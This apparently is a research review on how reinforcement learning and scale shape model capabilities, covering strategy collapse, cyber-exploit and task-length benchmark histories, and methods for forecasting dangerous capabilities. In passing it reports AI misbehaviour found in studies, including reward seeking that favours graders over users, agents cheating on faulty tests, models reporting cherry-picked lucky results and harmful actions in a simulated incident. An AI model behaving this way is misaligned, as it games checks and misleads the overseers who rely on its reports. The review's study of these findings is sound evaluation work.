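Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this tendency in a real model in July 2026. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They used artificial documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. The design is useful because the versions come from one learner and differ mainly in how much reinforcement learning they have had.

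*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) attempted a smaller replication on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always increase reward-seeking. Perhaps the amount or variety of training matters, as the mathematical models predict, but neither experiment varied these separately.

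### When one strategy crowds out the rest

The replicator equation predicts that the better of two strategies will eventually take over completely. This helps the model if that strategy is better on every problem, but otherwise the model may lose methods it still needs.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, think this explains a common failure in which a model improves for a while under reinforcement learning and then abruptly gets much worse. They observed the failure in two model families and with five versions of the training algorithm. When they prompted the failing models to use different solution methods, they found that many had become hard to reach. They call this *strategy collapse*.

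They assign two attempts to the same strategy if training on either makes the other more likely, and if training on any third attempt changes the likelihood of both in a similar way. This definition doesn't depend on a human observer's categories. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the groups roughly matched the solution methods that another language model had identified in the same attempts. This is a promising answer to the problem Hansen and colleagues had in studying children, where the number of strategies depended on the coding rules, although researchers must still choose how similar the changes have to be.

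Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training concentrates nearly all of a model's attempts at a question on one strategy. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate on varied questions. If both results hold, the model must eventually lose that accuracy.

Many training recipes include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but the penalty preserves little variety if it is small relative to the differences in reward. In the simplest case, the best mix under such a penalty gives each strategy a share proportional to its original share times e^(R/β), where R is its average reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If two strategies start out equal and their average rewards differ by 0.1, the better one gets 73% of attempts when β = 0.1 and 99.3% when β = 0.02.

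The researchers also propose an early warning. For each attempt i in a group, let v_i be the direction in which training would push the model's outputs to make that attempt more likely. Their index is

|Σ v_i|² / Σ |v_i|²

The index equals 1 if the directions are unrelated and the size of the group if they are identical, so a group of eight identical attempts scores 8. In the run shown, the index crossed its alarm level of 1.013 early in training, well before accuracy fell. Such an alarm warns that accuracy will fall but gives little indication of when.

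To prevent collapse, Huang and colleagues prompted the model to try several methods on each training problem and added a term that stopped any one method from dominating. The models stayed accurate and beat the alternatives by up to 13.4 percentage points. This supports their explanation, though the prompts might also have helped by suggesting good methods.

Collapse is not inevitable. The model in *Select and Improve* kept both of its methods because each was best for some of the problems. Reflection trained Beam on more than 100 million attempts over four weeks and reports that the model's capabilities were still improving. The theorems apply to particular algorithms and step sizes over a limited number of steps, so a large run with varied tasks may not meet their conditions.

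### Old methods used more often, or new ones?

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning largely changes how often a model uses methods it already has. Trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts. If the argument is right, thorough enough testing of the starting model could reveal what the trained model will be able to do.

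Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose the original model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Training raises A to 60%, but the model loses the method it needs for B. The average success rate per attempt rises from 6% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only A.

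*Select and Improve* supports Yue and colleagues' main point. During reinforcement learning, its models improved their methods and learned when to use them, but none developed a new one. Models that had seen only one method kept using it, even on problems where it worked badly.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) traces much of the change to a small number of the model's choices. A base model wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, with a few of its choices replaced by those of the version trained by reinforcement learning, and reached much of the trained model's accuracy. In one comparison on 120 problems, this mixture solved 19.0% at the smallest number of attempts, compared with 19.8% for the trained model. At the largest number of attempts, it solved 67.5%, compared with 61.4%. The mixture apparently gained most of the benefit of training while keeping more of the base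 model's variety than the trained model did.

Some of the replaced choices were words such as "Wait", which a model uses to interrupt itself and reconsider. The base model used "Wait" only 0.3 times per solution, but using fixed rules to make it say the word much more often did not produce the same improvement. Using a method more often is therefore not enough if the model doesn't also use it at the right points. The experiment tested only fixed rules, so a better rule for placing the same words might have worked.

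By contrast, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) argue in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into new, higher-level strategies. They studied this in an artificial system of rewriting rules where they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained, so they could tell whether a strategy that seemed new was already in it.

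Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose an exploit needs five steps, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the exploit once in 100,000 attempts on average, and 256 attempts would have a 0.26% chance of at least one success. If training on shorter problems raised the success rate for each step to 90%, the model would complete the exploit 59% of the time. Researchers could disagree about whether training had made an existing sequence more likely or given the model a new strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues would say it had improved an existing method, since they count learning to chain more steps together as improvement.

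For safety, whether anyone could have detected the ability beforehand matters more than the label. Testing the starting model on the whole exploit would almost certainly have found nothing, but testing it on each step separately would have found a 10% success rate on every step.

### Methods that never appear

Neither equation explains where a new method comes from. In the replicator equation, if x is zero then dx/dt is also zero, so an absent strategy stays absent, however useful it would be. The Price equation has the same limit. Soubki and colleagues found this in a simulation, where a trait that appeared in no output could not become more common. A language model rarely gives any sequence a probability of exactly zero, but a rare enough method may never appear in a finite number of attempts.

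Developers get around this by teaching the model the strategy before reinforcement learning. Reflection wanted Beam to admit when it didn't know an answer. The model rarely did this, so Reflection first fine-tuned it on example responses, two thirds of which declined to answer. Reinforcement learning then awarded 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected score than declining only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. Confident errors became less common. As Reflection points out, the model had learned when to answer but no new facts, so training had changed a propensity.

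When nobody plants a method, chance can decide whether the model learns it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which reinforcement learning can amplify small differences in the starting probabilities of behaviours. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how common a useful action has to be at the start for the model to learn it. They trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle game in which a familiar rule sometimes stops working. With this setup, they knew the right action and how likely the model was to try it.

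When the right action was rare, a run either learned to use it everywhere or never learned it. Every model could take the action from the start, but this pattern looks exactly like the acquisition of a discrete skill. A run's success depended mainly on the expected number of groups of attempts that contained a winning use of the action. With about 35 such groups, a run had a 50% chance of learning it. The expected number of these groups predicted the outcome for groups of 4 to 256 attempts and for models with 1.3 million to 85 million parameters, although the threshold varied with the model and the training settings.

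If a useful method succeeded whenever the model tried it, and reached even odds after appearing in 35 groups of attempts, a developer could estimate how much training it would need. A method that appears once in 1,000 attempts turns up in about 1.6% of groups of 16, so it would reach even odds after about 2,200 groups. A method that appears once in 10,000 attempts would need about 21,900. A developer could therefore bring the rarer method to even odds by training ten times as long, without changing the model or the tasks.

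## How dangerous capabilities have appeared in frontier models

A developer must know how often a rare method appears to work out how much training it needs. Outsiders almost never know this frequency for a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), but they do have test scores. For a few dangerous capabilities, there are now scores from enough successive models on the same test to form a short history, which may show a sudden jump, a gradual rise or a changing mix of methods. The most usable histories are for computer tasks, where a program can check the result within minutes.

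### Attacks on computer systems

One of the sharpest rises was in Anthropic's Firefox test, where Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. The gap between the two models looks much smaller in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

In AISI's simulation The Last Ones, a model has to take over a company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22, in ten attempts each. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in three of its attempts.

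The average number of steps rose by 38%, which looks like gradual improvement, but complete attacks went from none in ten to three in ten, which looks more like a discrete step. Mythos Preview's ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three complete attacks account for 96 of those, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly further than Opus 4.6 usually got. About four fifths of Mythos Preview's advantage therefore came from the three complete attacks. There may have been an obstacle somewhere past the halfway point that it overcame on only some attempts. Only the transcripts could show whether it did so with a method that Opus 4.6 lacked.

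AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, tested later, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and its 3 successes in 10 attempts are stronger evidence of improvement. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of Cooling Tower, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

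AISI concludes that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new model release. Two checkpoints of one model are closer to a single learner than two different models are.

Progress looks more gradual on AISI's shorter tasks, capture-the-flag challenges in which a model has to find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness in a system. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, but other models scored in between. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives pass rates on AISI's expert-level tasks of 48.6% for Opus 4.7, 52.4% for GPT-5.4, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. These rates are averages over many tasks, so they may hide all-or-nothing results on single tasks.

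The same problem affects a more recent comparison in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges built around real systems, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved 86. Astra therefore solved at least 52 challenges that Sol did not. But these totals may count a challenge that Sol would solve once in fifty attempts as a failure, just like one it could never solve, and only the second would be consistent with Sol lacking a skill.

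A model's test score can also jump because the model has seen the answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried about this kind of contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. Astra still did far better than Sol and used far fewer tokens. In the study of children's arithmetic shortcuts, a sudden drop in solution time revealed a new method. Astra could likewise have used fewer tokens because it had found a new method, or because it made fewer mistakes with the old one.

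### The length of tasks

A *time horizon* summarises a model's performance on many tasks in one number, the length of task at which the model succeeds with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success on tasks of different lengths and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

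Of these histories, METR's time horizons show the clearest gradual rise. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, according to an emptysqua.re review of METR's work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes and o3 nearly two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the best public models at about 12 hours by early 2026, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 61 hours. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

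The 80% horizon in early 2026 was only about 1.5 hours, an eighth of the 50% horizon. On an S-shaped curve like METR's, that gap means the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.6 each time task length doubles. If the curve keeps its shape, a new model with twice the horizon would raise the success rate on tasks of a given length from 10% to only 15%. Raising it from 10% to 50% would take a horizon 27 times as long.

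But the curve is smooth partly because it averages over tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and a model that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a 53% chance of passing all six, so the first group probably includes some tasks that GPT-5 would occasionally fail. Even so, much of the slope could come from models switching from nearly always failing a task to nearly always succeeding at it, with the switch happening at different times for different tasks. A tester looking for competing methods would start with the tasks that had mixed results.

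In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' 80% time horizons on its own cyber tasks were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can't tell whether these two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

AISI also has few tasks left that are hard enough to test these models. Only six take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved only five of them every time, but the same model solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

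METR's measurements have a similar ceiling, and it considers those above 16 hours unreliable. Cheating also makes measurement harder. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

### Automated AI research

A model that can do AI research without oversight might speed up the development of its successors, so several developers track this capability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the work of coding agents inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

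Unlike METR's tasks, these were whatever researchers chose to give the agents, and OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed. Such a change could raise the overall success rate substantially even if the agents didn't improve. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring went from 10% to 40% of the tasks, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% with no change in the success rate for either kind. Researchers who trust the agents more might also give them harder work, in which case the published figures would understate the improvement.

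Anthropic's index rose even faster. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude counts as leading a task only if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Many similar tasks could therefore cross that threshold at about the same time if Claude's share of the work grew from 45% to 55%. The index also relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

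*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) controlled conditions much more tightly. It gave 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 the same eight research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code for all of them. Most models attempted every problem six times, with up to 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same limits, and the best expert's result was the baseline.

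The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed to reach it. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among the leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. But the models' final scores relative to the expert doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

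The same experiments therefore produced a bend on one measure and a steady slope on the other. Diminishing returns might explain part of the difference. If the expert gets 95% of the final result in 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest, a slightly better model might reach the expert's final score in 20 hours. It would then have a multiplier of 2, yet might finish only a few per cent ahead. Neither measure shows whether the newer models chose a different kind of experiment or chose better experiments of the same kind.

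InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, requires a model to invent a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours to match the gains from a method that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen. Sol's best method achieved 35% of those gains on a generous reading, but 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and reported the lucky results.

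GPT-6 Astra later got the highest score, but it had probably seen the published method in its training data, and it built its solution from a partial reconstruction of that method. On a chart, its score would still look like the next point on a rising curve. A child who switches from counting to recalling answers also scores better by using a different strategy, but Astra's strategy bypassed the ability the test was supposed to measure. Owen and Bye found this out only because they examined how the model had worked.

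### When the inclination changes

A score can also change because a model becomes more or less inclined to do something it could do all along. Anthropic simulated an earlier incident involving Claude Mythos 5 and tested two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in the simulation. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates Anthropic found concerning.

The newer models still sometimes behaved in the same ways, so the decline looks more like a change in propensity than a loss of ability. But they took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. A model's beliefs about its situation may therefore affect how often it acts harmfully, which makes the result harder to apply to real systems.

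In another experiment, a forbidden behaviour became much more common without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could report the fault or, against its instructions, write code that cheated to pass. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Others could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

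The model's parameters were identical in all these cases. The record might have shown the agents both how to cheat and that cheating was tolerated, but Vaid's other comparisons help to separate the two. When agents learned only that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that information. These 30 had no example to copy, so they already had a method. When agents instead saw a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, cheating rose only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Learning that cheating was tolerated apparently mattered more than seeing how to do it, although attributing the snippet to an accepted teammate, which should also have suggested tolerance, had no further effect.

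Siegler and Jenkins saw something similar when hard problems led children who already had the min strategy to use it much more.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that would be accepted, it reported the faulty test instead. Vaid doubts that cheating was too difficult for the model, since it recognised the fault every time. A model can therefore score zero for cheating even if it is able to cheat.

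### Why these histories fit both pictures

Each history contains few models. AISI recalculated its estimate of 4.7 months with each model left out in turn, and the results ranged only from 4.1 to 5.0 months. This supports the estimate of the average pace, but it doesn't show what happened between one model and the next. METR also warns that its list is incomplete. As of its May 2026 update, it had no horizons for Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

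Often the test changes too. METR (2026) increased its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. For each model it also chooses a *scaffold*, the software that supplies tools and manages the model's work, and adjusts it to avoid spurious failures. This is the right policy for measuring the best a model can do, but it makes models' methods harder to compare, because a new tool can change how a model approaches a task even if the model has learned nothing.

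Successive frontier models differ not only in size but also in their training text, their reinforcement learning and the amount of computing they use for each answer, so none of these histories is a scaling curve in the sense that Wei and colleagues or Michaud and colleagues meant. Epoch AI found that several measures of progress accelerated at about the time when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024. That acceleration could reflect new skills or a better general method that models began to use on almost everything.

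Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may eventually provide a rough test of whether the jumps in cyber scores by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 recur. AISI runs open-weight models on the same cyber tests, and in 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed models. AISI does not predict whether they will reproduce the jumps. If several developers' open-weight models passed gradually through the scores in between, a discrete step would look less likely to be a general feature of the capability. Outsiders could also examine the internals of open-weight models, which they can't do with Mythos Preview.

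The most serious gap is that testers rarely publish attempts sorted by method, though there are partial exceptions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI separated cyber runs in which models broke the rules from those in which they did not, and found attempts to cheat by all five models it examined. Jaffe and Sherburn discarded results that models had obtained by forbidden means. Separating honest from dishonest attempts helps correct scores, but it does not distinguish between different honest methods.

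### What a published record would need

Suppose a model succeeds on 2% of attempts at some task and its successor on 48%. Sorting the attempts by method could reveal any of these invented histories:

| What changed | Share of attempts using the successful method | Success rate when using it | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of an existing method | 4% → 96% | 50% → 50% | 2% → 48% |
| Skill in carrying it out | 96% → 96% | 2% → 50% | 2% → 48% |
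| A new method arrived | 0% → 96% | none → 50% | 2% → 48% |

In the third history, the earlier model's 2% came from a weak substitute. The overlapping-strategies view predicts the first history, and the discrete-skill view best fits the third. The second could fit either view, since a method can improve gradually or through a series of small discrete skills. Real histories would probably mix all three.

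To fill in such a table, a tester would have to give both models the same tasks, tools and token budget, and publish the results of every attempt, including how far the failed ones got. People who didn't know which model had produced each transcript would then sort the attempts into categories fixed in advance. A second group should sort the same transcripts independently, because the number of methods there seem to be can depend on the categories, as it did with the simulated hybrid strategy in children's arithmetic.

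Sorting still can't show whether a method is missing or just too rare to have appeared, so the tester could also describe the successor's method to the earlier model and ask it to use that method every time. If the earlier model's success rate rose to nearly 50%, it could already use the method but hadn't been choosing it. If the rate hardly changed, the tester could test each stage of the method separately.

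If the two models belong to one training run, the developer could also repeat all this on the checkpoints between them. AISI has already tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on the same ranges. Sorting the transcripts from those tests by method would show whether the newer checkpoint got through Cooling Tower by a method the older one never tried.

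## Forecasting when a dangerous capability will arrive

Suppose a developer has tested three successive models on the same browser exploit, and they succeeded on 0.1%, 0.5% and 2.4% of attempts. The developer wants to know how soon a model will succeed most of the time. The developer needs different measurements depending on whether models acquire the capability in discrete steps or through overlapping, competing strategies, and the two views can lead to very different forecasts.

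If models acquire skills in discrete steps, the forecaster lists the skills the exploit requires, identifies which ones the latest model lacks, and estimates how often each missing skill would help predict the training text. The arrival rule of Michaud and colleagues then gives the amount of data a model needs, which is the number of relevant examples needed to learn a skill divided by that frequency. The models' success rates hardly matter, because they come from whatever the models do in place of the missing skill.

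If capabilities are acquired through overlapping strategies, success rates are the main evidence for a forecast. The forecaster wants to know what share of attempts already use the effective method and how much better it works than the alternatives. Reflection's forecasts for Beam came close to this approach, since they started from how common a behaviour was and how well it scored.

### Extrapolating in log-odds

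The *log-odds* of a success rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. They are zero when p is 50%, negative below that and positive above it. They have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line in log-odds never predicts a rate below 0% or above 100%. They also fit the overlapping-strategies picture, because under the replicator equation a constant advantage raises a method's log-odds by the same amount at every step.

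The three success rates have log-odds of about −6.9, −5.3 and −3.7. These rise by about 1.6 per generation, so the odds grow about fivefold each time. Adding 1.6 three more times gives −2.1, −0.5 and 1.1, so the forecast success rates for the next three models are 11%, 38% and 75%.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of scale. Extending a straight line through the last two percentages would give 4%, 6% and 8%. Multiplying the rate by 4.9 each time, the average growth so far, would give 12%, 58% and an impossible 282%.

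Even if the log-odds do follow a straight line, three measurements are too few to estimate that line precisely. If the developer made 1,000 attempts with each model, the rates correspond to 1, 5 and 24 successes. With counts this small, the 95% range for the forecast is roughly 4% to 24% for the fourth model and 22% to 97% for the sixth. The advantage also may not stay constant from one generation to the next, since developers change their training methods.

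### How the same scores can lead elsewhere

The forecast of 75% assumes that the method could eventually succeed every time. Suppose instead that it works on only half the attempts that use it. The first three models would then have used it in 0.2%, 1% and 4.8% of attempts, which is also a rise of about 1.6 in log-odds per generation. Extending that trend and halving the shares gives success rates of 10%, 28% and 43% for the next three models. The two forecasts are almost the same for the fourth model, but by the sixth they have diverged to 75% and 43%.

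A lower ceiling would make the forecast much worse. Perhaps all the early successes came from reusing old attacks, which can never work more than 5% of the time. Constant growth towards that ceiling would have put the second model at 0.6% instead of 0.5%. That is a difference of one success in 1,000 attempts, so the early scores can't rule out a 5% ceiling. With that ceiling, the next three models would score about 4%, 5% and 5%.

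The discrete-skill forecast starts from the same weak method. Suppose the transcripts show that every attempt failed at or before a certain step. Suppose also that knowing this step would help a model predict one token in 60 billion, and that a model needs 1,000 relevant examples to learn it. A model should then learn the step after 60 trillion tokens. If the first three models trained on 5, 10 and 20 trillion tokens and the developer keeps doubling the amount, the fifth model (80 trillion) will be the first to have the step, since the fourth will have trained on only 40 trillion. Suppose the completed method works 60% of the time.

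| What produced the early successes | Fourth model | Fifth model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method that could eventually always succeed | 11% | 38% | 75% |
| A method that works half the time | 10% | 28% | 43% |
| A weak method with a 5% ceiling | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| The same weak method, until the fifth model learns the missing step | 4% | 60% | 60% |

The last row looks precise only because the inputs are given in the example. If the true frequency were three times higher than estimated, the third model should already have learned the step, and if it were three times lower, even the sixth would lack it. The rule also applies only to learning from text, while much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

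### Measuring very small success rates

All of these forecasts need success rates that ordinary tests often record as zero. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a method called PassUntil, which samples answers to a question until one or two are right or it reaches a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of right answers divided by the number of attempts.

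They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. If N is the number of parameters, their formula is

success rate = e^(−c × N^(−a))

where c and a are constants. It follows from assuming that the loss on each token of the right answer falls as a power law. They fitted the constants separately for each question, because easy questions approach 100% while hard ones are still near zero. For questions with too few successes to fit, they also used the model's loss on the reference answer.

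| Task | Predicted | Actual | Error relative to the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, first training mix | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% too low |
| Writing code, second training mix | 4.402% | 4.279% | 3% too high |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% too high |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% too high |

These are good forecasts of very low rates, though the paper emphasises the smallest of the four errors, 0.05%. The forecasts also extrapolated only a short way, to a model with 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one used to make them and about 2.6 times the training compute, since the amount of training data grew in proportion to model size.

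Some tasks did not follow the formula. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, performance improved at an increasing rate as the models grew. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts per question.

Hu and colleagues considered two explanations for the acceleration. The first was that a model contains several methods, or "circuits", and its success rate is that of the best one. If each method follows the formula, the combined curve accelerates when a faster-improving method overtakes the rest. The second was that the tasks require several steps, but they proved that if each step follows the formula, improvement on the whole task slows down relative to it, because the hardest step eventually limits progress.

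An invented example shows how this could mislead a forecaster. The old method improves slowly as models double in size, while the new one starts from almost nothing but improves quickly:

| Model size | Old method | New method | Observed (the better of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.00001% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 14% | 14% |
| 16 | 3.8% | 37% | 37% |

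A forecaster who fitted the formula to the first three observed rates would expect about 3% at size 8, but the model would reach 14%. The new method was present at every size and its rate followed the formula exactly, so the jump to 14% didn't come from a new skill. Competing strategies can therefore produce the kind of surprise that people usually associate with discrete skills.

A curve that allowed for two methods fitted the accelerating tasks better, but Hu and colleagues fitted it after seeing the results. They call their test of this explanation superficial, and they did not use the curve to predict how a larger model would perform.

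### Forecasting more attempts with the same model

Later work addressed the narrower problem of predicting what a finished model will do when far more people use it than tested it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful answer, even if no harmful answer had appeared. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of prompts.

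Let p be the highest probability of a harmful answer among n prompts. In this method, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose p is 0.1% for 100 prompts and 1% for 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more reductions by a third give 3.1 and 2.0, so p should be about 5% for 10,000 prompts and about 13% for 100,000.

The tests covered requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

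The method has worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as in the test. It assumes that later prompts are of the same kind as those in the test, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, studied repeated attempts at the same problem. Earlier researchers had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of the number of attempts. Such a line can predict success rates above 100%, as in the 282% forecast for the exploit. It can also fit a pattern that dominates when there are few attempts and miss the one that dominates as attempts increase.

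Kazdan and colleagues instead estimated how success rates vary across problems, and made more of their attempts on the problems with the fewest successes. Their method predicted the results of up to 1,000 attempts per problem better than the earlier methods on programming, mathematics and harmful requests. They note that frontier developers would need to forecast several orders of magnitude further.

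None of this predicts when a future model will acquire a capability. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model and doesn't predict or limit what that model can do after more training. Pass@k can show that a method already exists, which is useful for a forecast based on overlapping strategies, but the forecaster still has to estimate how quickly the method will become more common.

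### When every current model fails

Sometimes there is no success rate to extrapolate. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples bring it forward further. They described the score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss. The score stays at a baseline, B, until the loss falls below the emergence point, E, and then rises in a straight line with slope A.

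They fine-tuned checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters on different numbers of examples and measured how E changed. They then extended that trend back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. They checked the forecast on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The forecasts for all four tests were within 0.1 nats of loss of the true emergence point (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They worked up to 4.3 times the training compute in advance for MMLU and 3.9 times for school mathematics problems, but only 2.3 times for judging grammar and 1.9 times for common-sense questions. If a developer uses four times as much compute for each new model, the best result gives about one generation's notice. Snell and colleagues compare these leads with the 1,000-fold lead OpenAI reported for GPT-4, which applied to abilities that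 smaller models already showed.

A tolerance of 0.1 nats also allows large errors in the forecast model size. Snell and colleagues forecast that the Llama 2 models, which almost never solved a set of hard programming problems, would begin to do so at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The predicted improvement in loss between the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, and one with 325 billion was only 0.15 nats, so an error of 0.1 nats could put the forecast size off by a factor of nearly three. Nobody could check this forecast, because Meta did not release a Llama 2 model that large.

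Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning has this effect. It might supply the examples a model needs to learn a missing skill, or lead the model to use a method it already has. The forecast may work in both cases, so it is useful even to someone who can't decide between the two pictures. But Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may help less with agents, which have to combine many skills.

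### Forecasting from a prerequisite

A forecaster who knows an ability's prerequisites can watch for those instead. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this on induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. Its prerequisite is an attention head that attends to the previous token.

Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and its prerequisite appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the training time. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it mostly detected the ability as it appeared.

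The forecasts were ranges, 300 steps wide in the original experiment. Across four evaluations, three of which used new training settings or a new artificial language, 39 of 40 runs fell within the forecast range. This record is impressive, but the task was easier than it might seem, because a forecaster who always guessed step 6,525, the middle of the original range of arrival times, would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps.

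The fixed delay failed when Howe changed the training speed. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the prerequisite and the ability. A proportional rule worked better:

time of ability ≈ 1.19 × time of prerequisite

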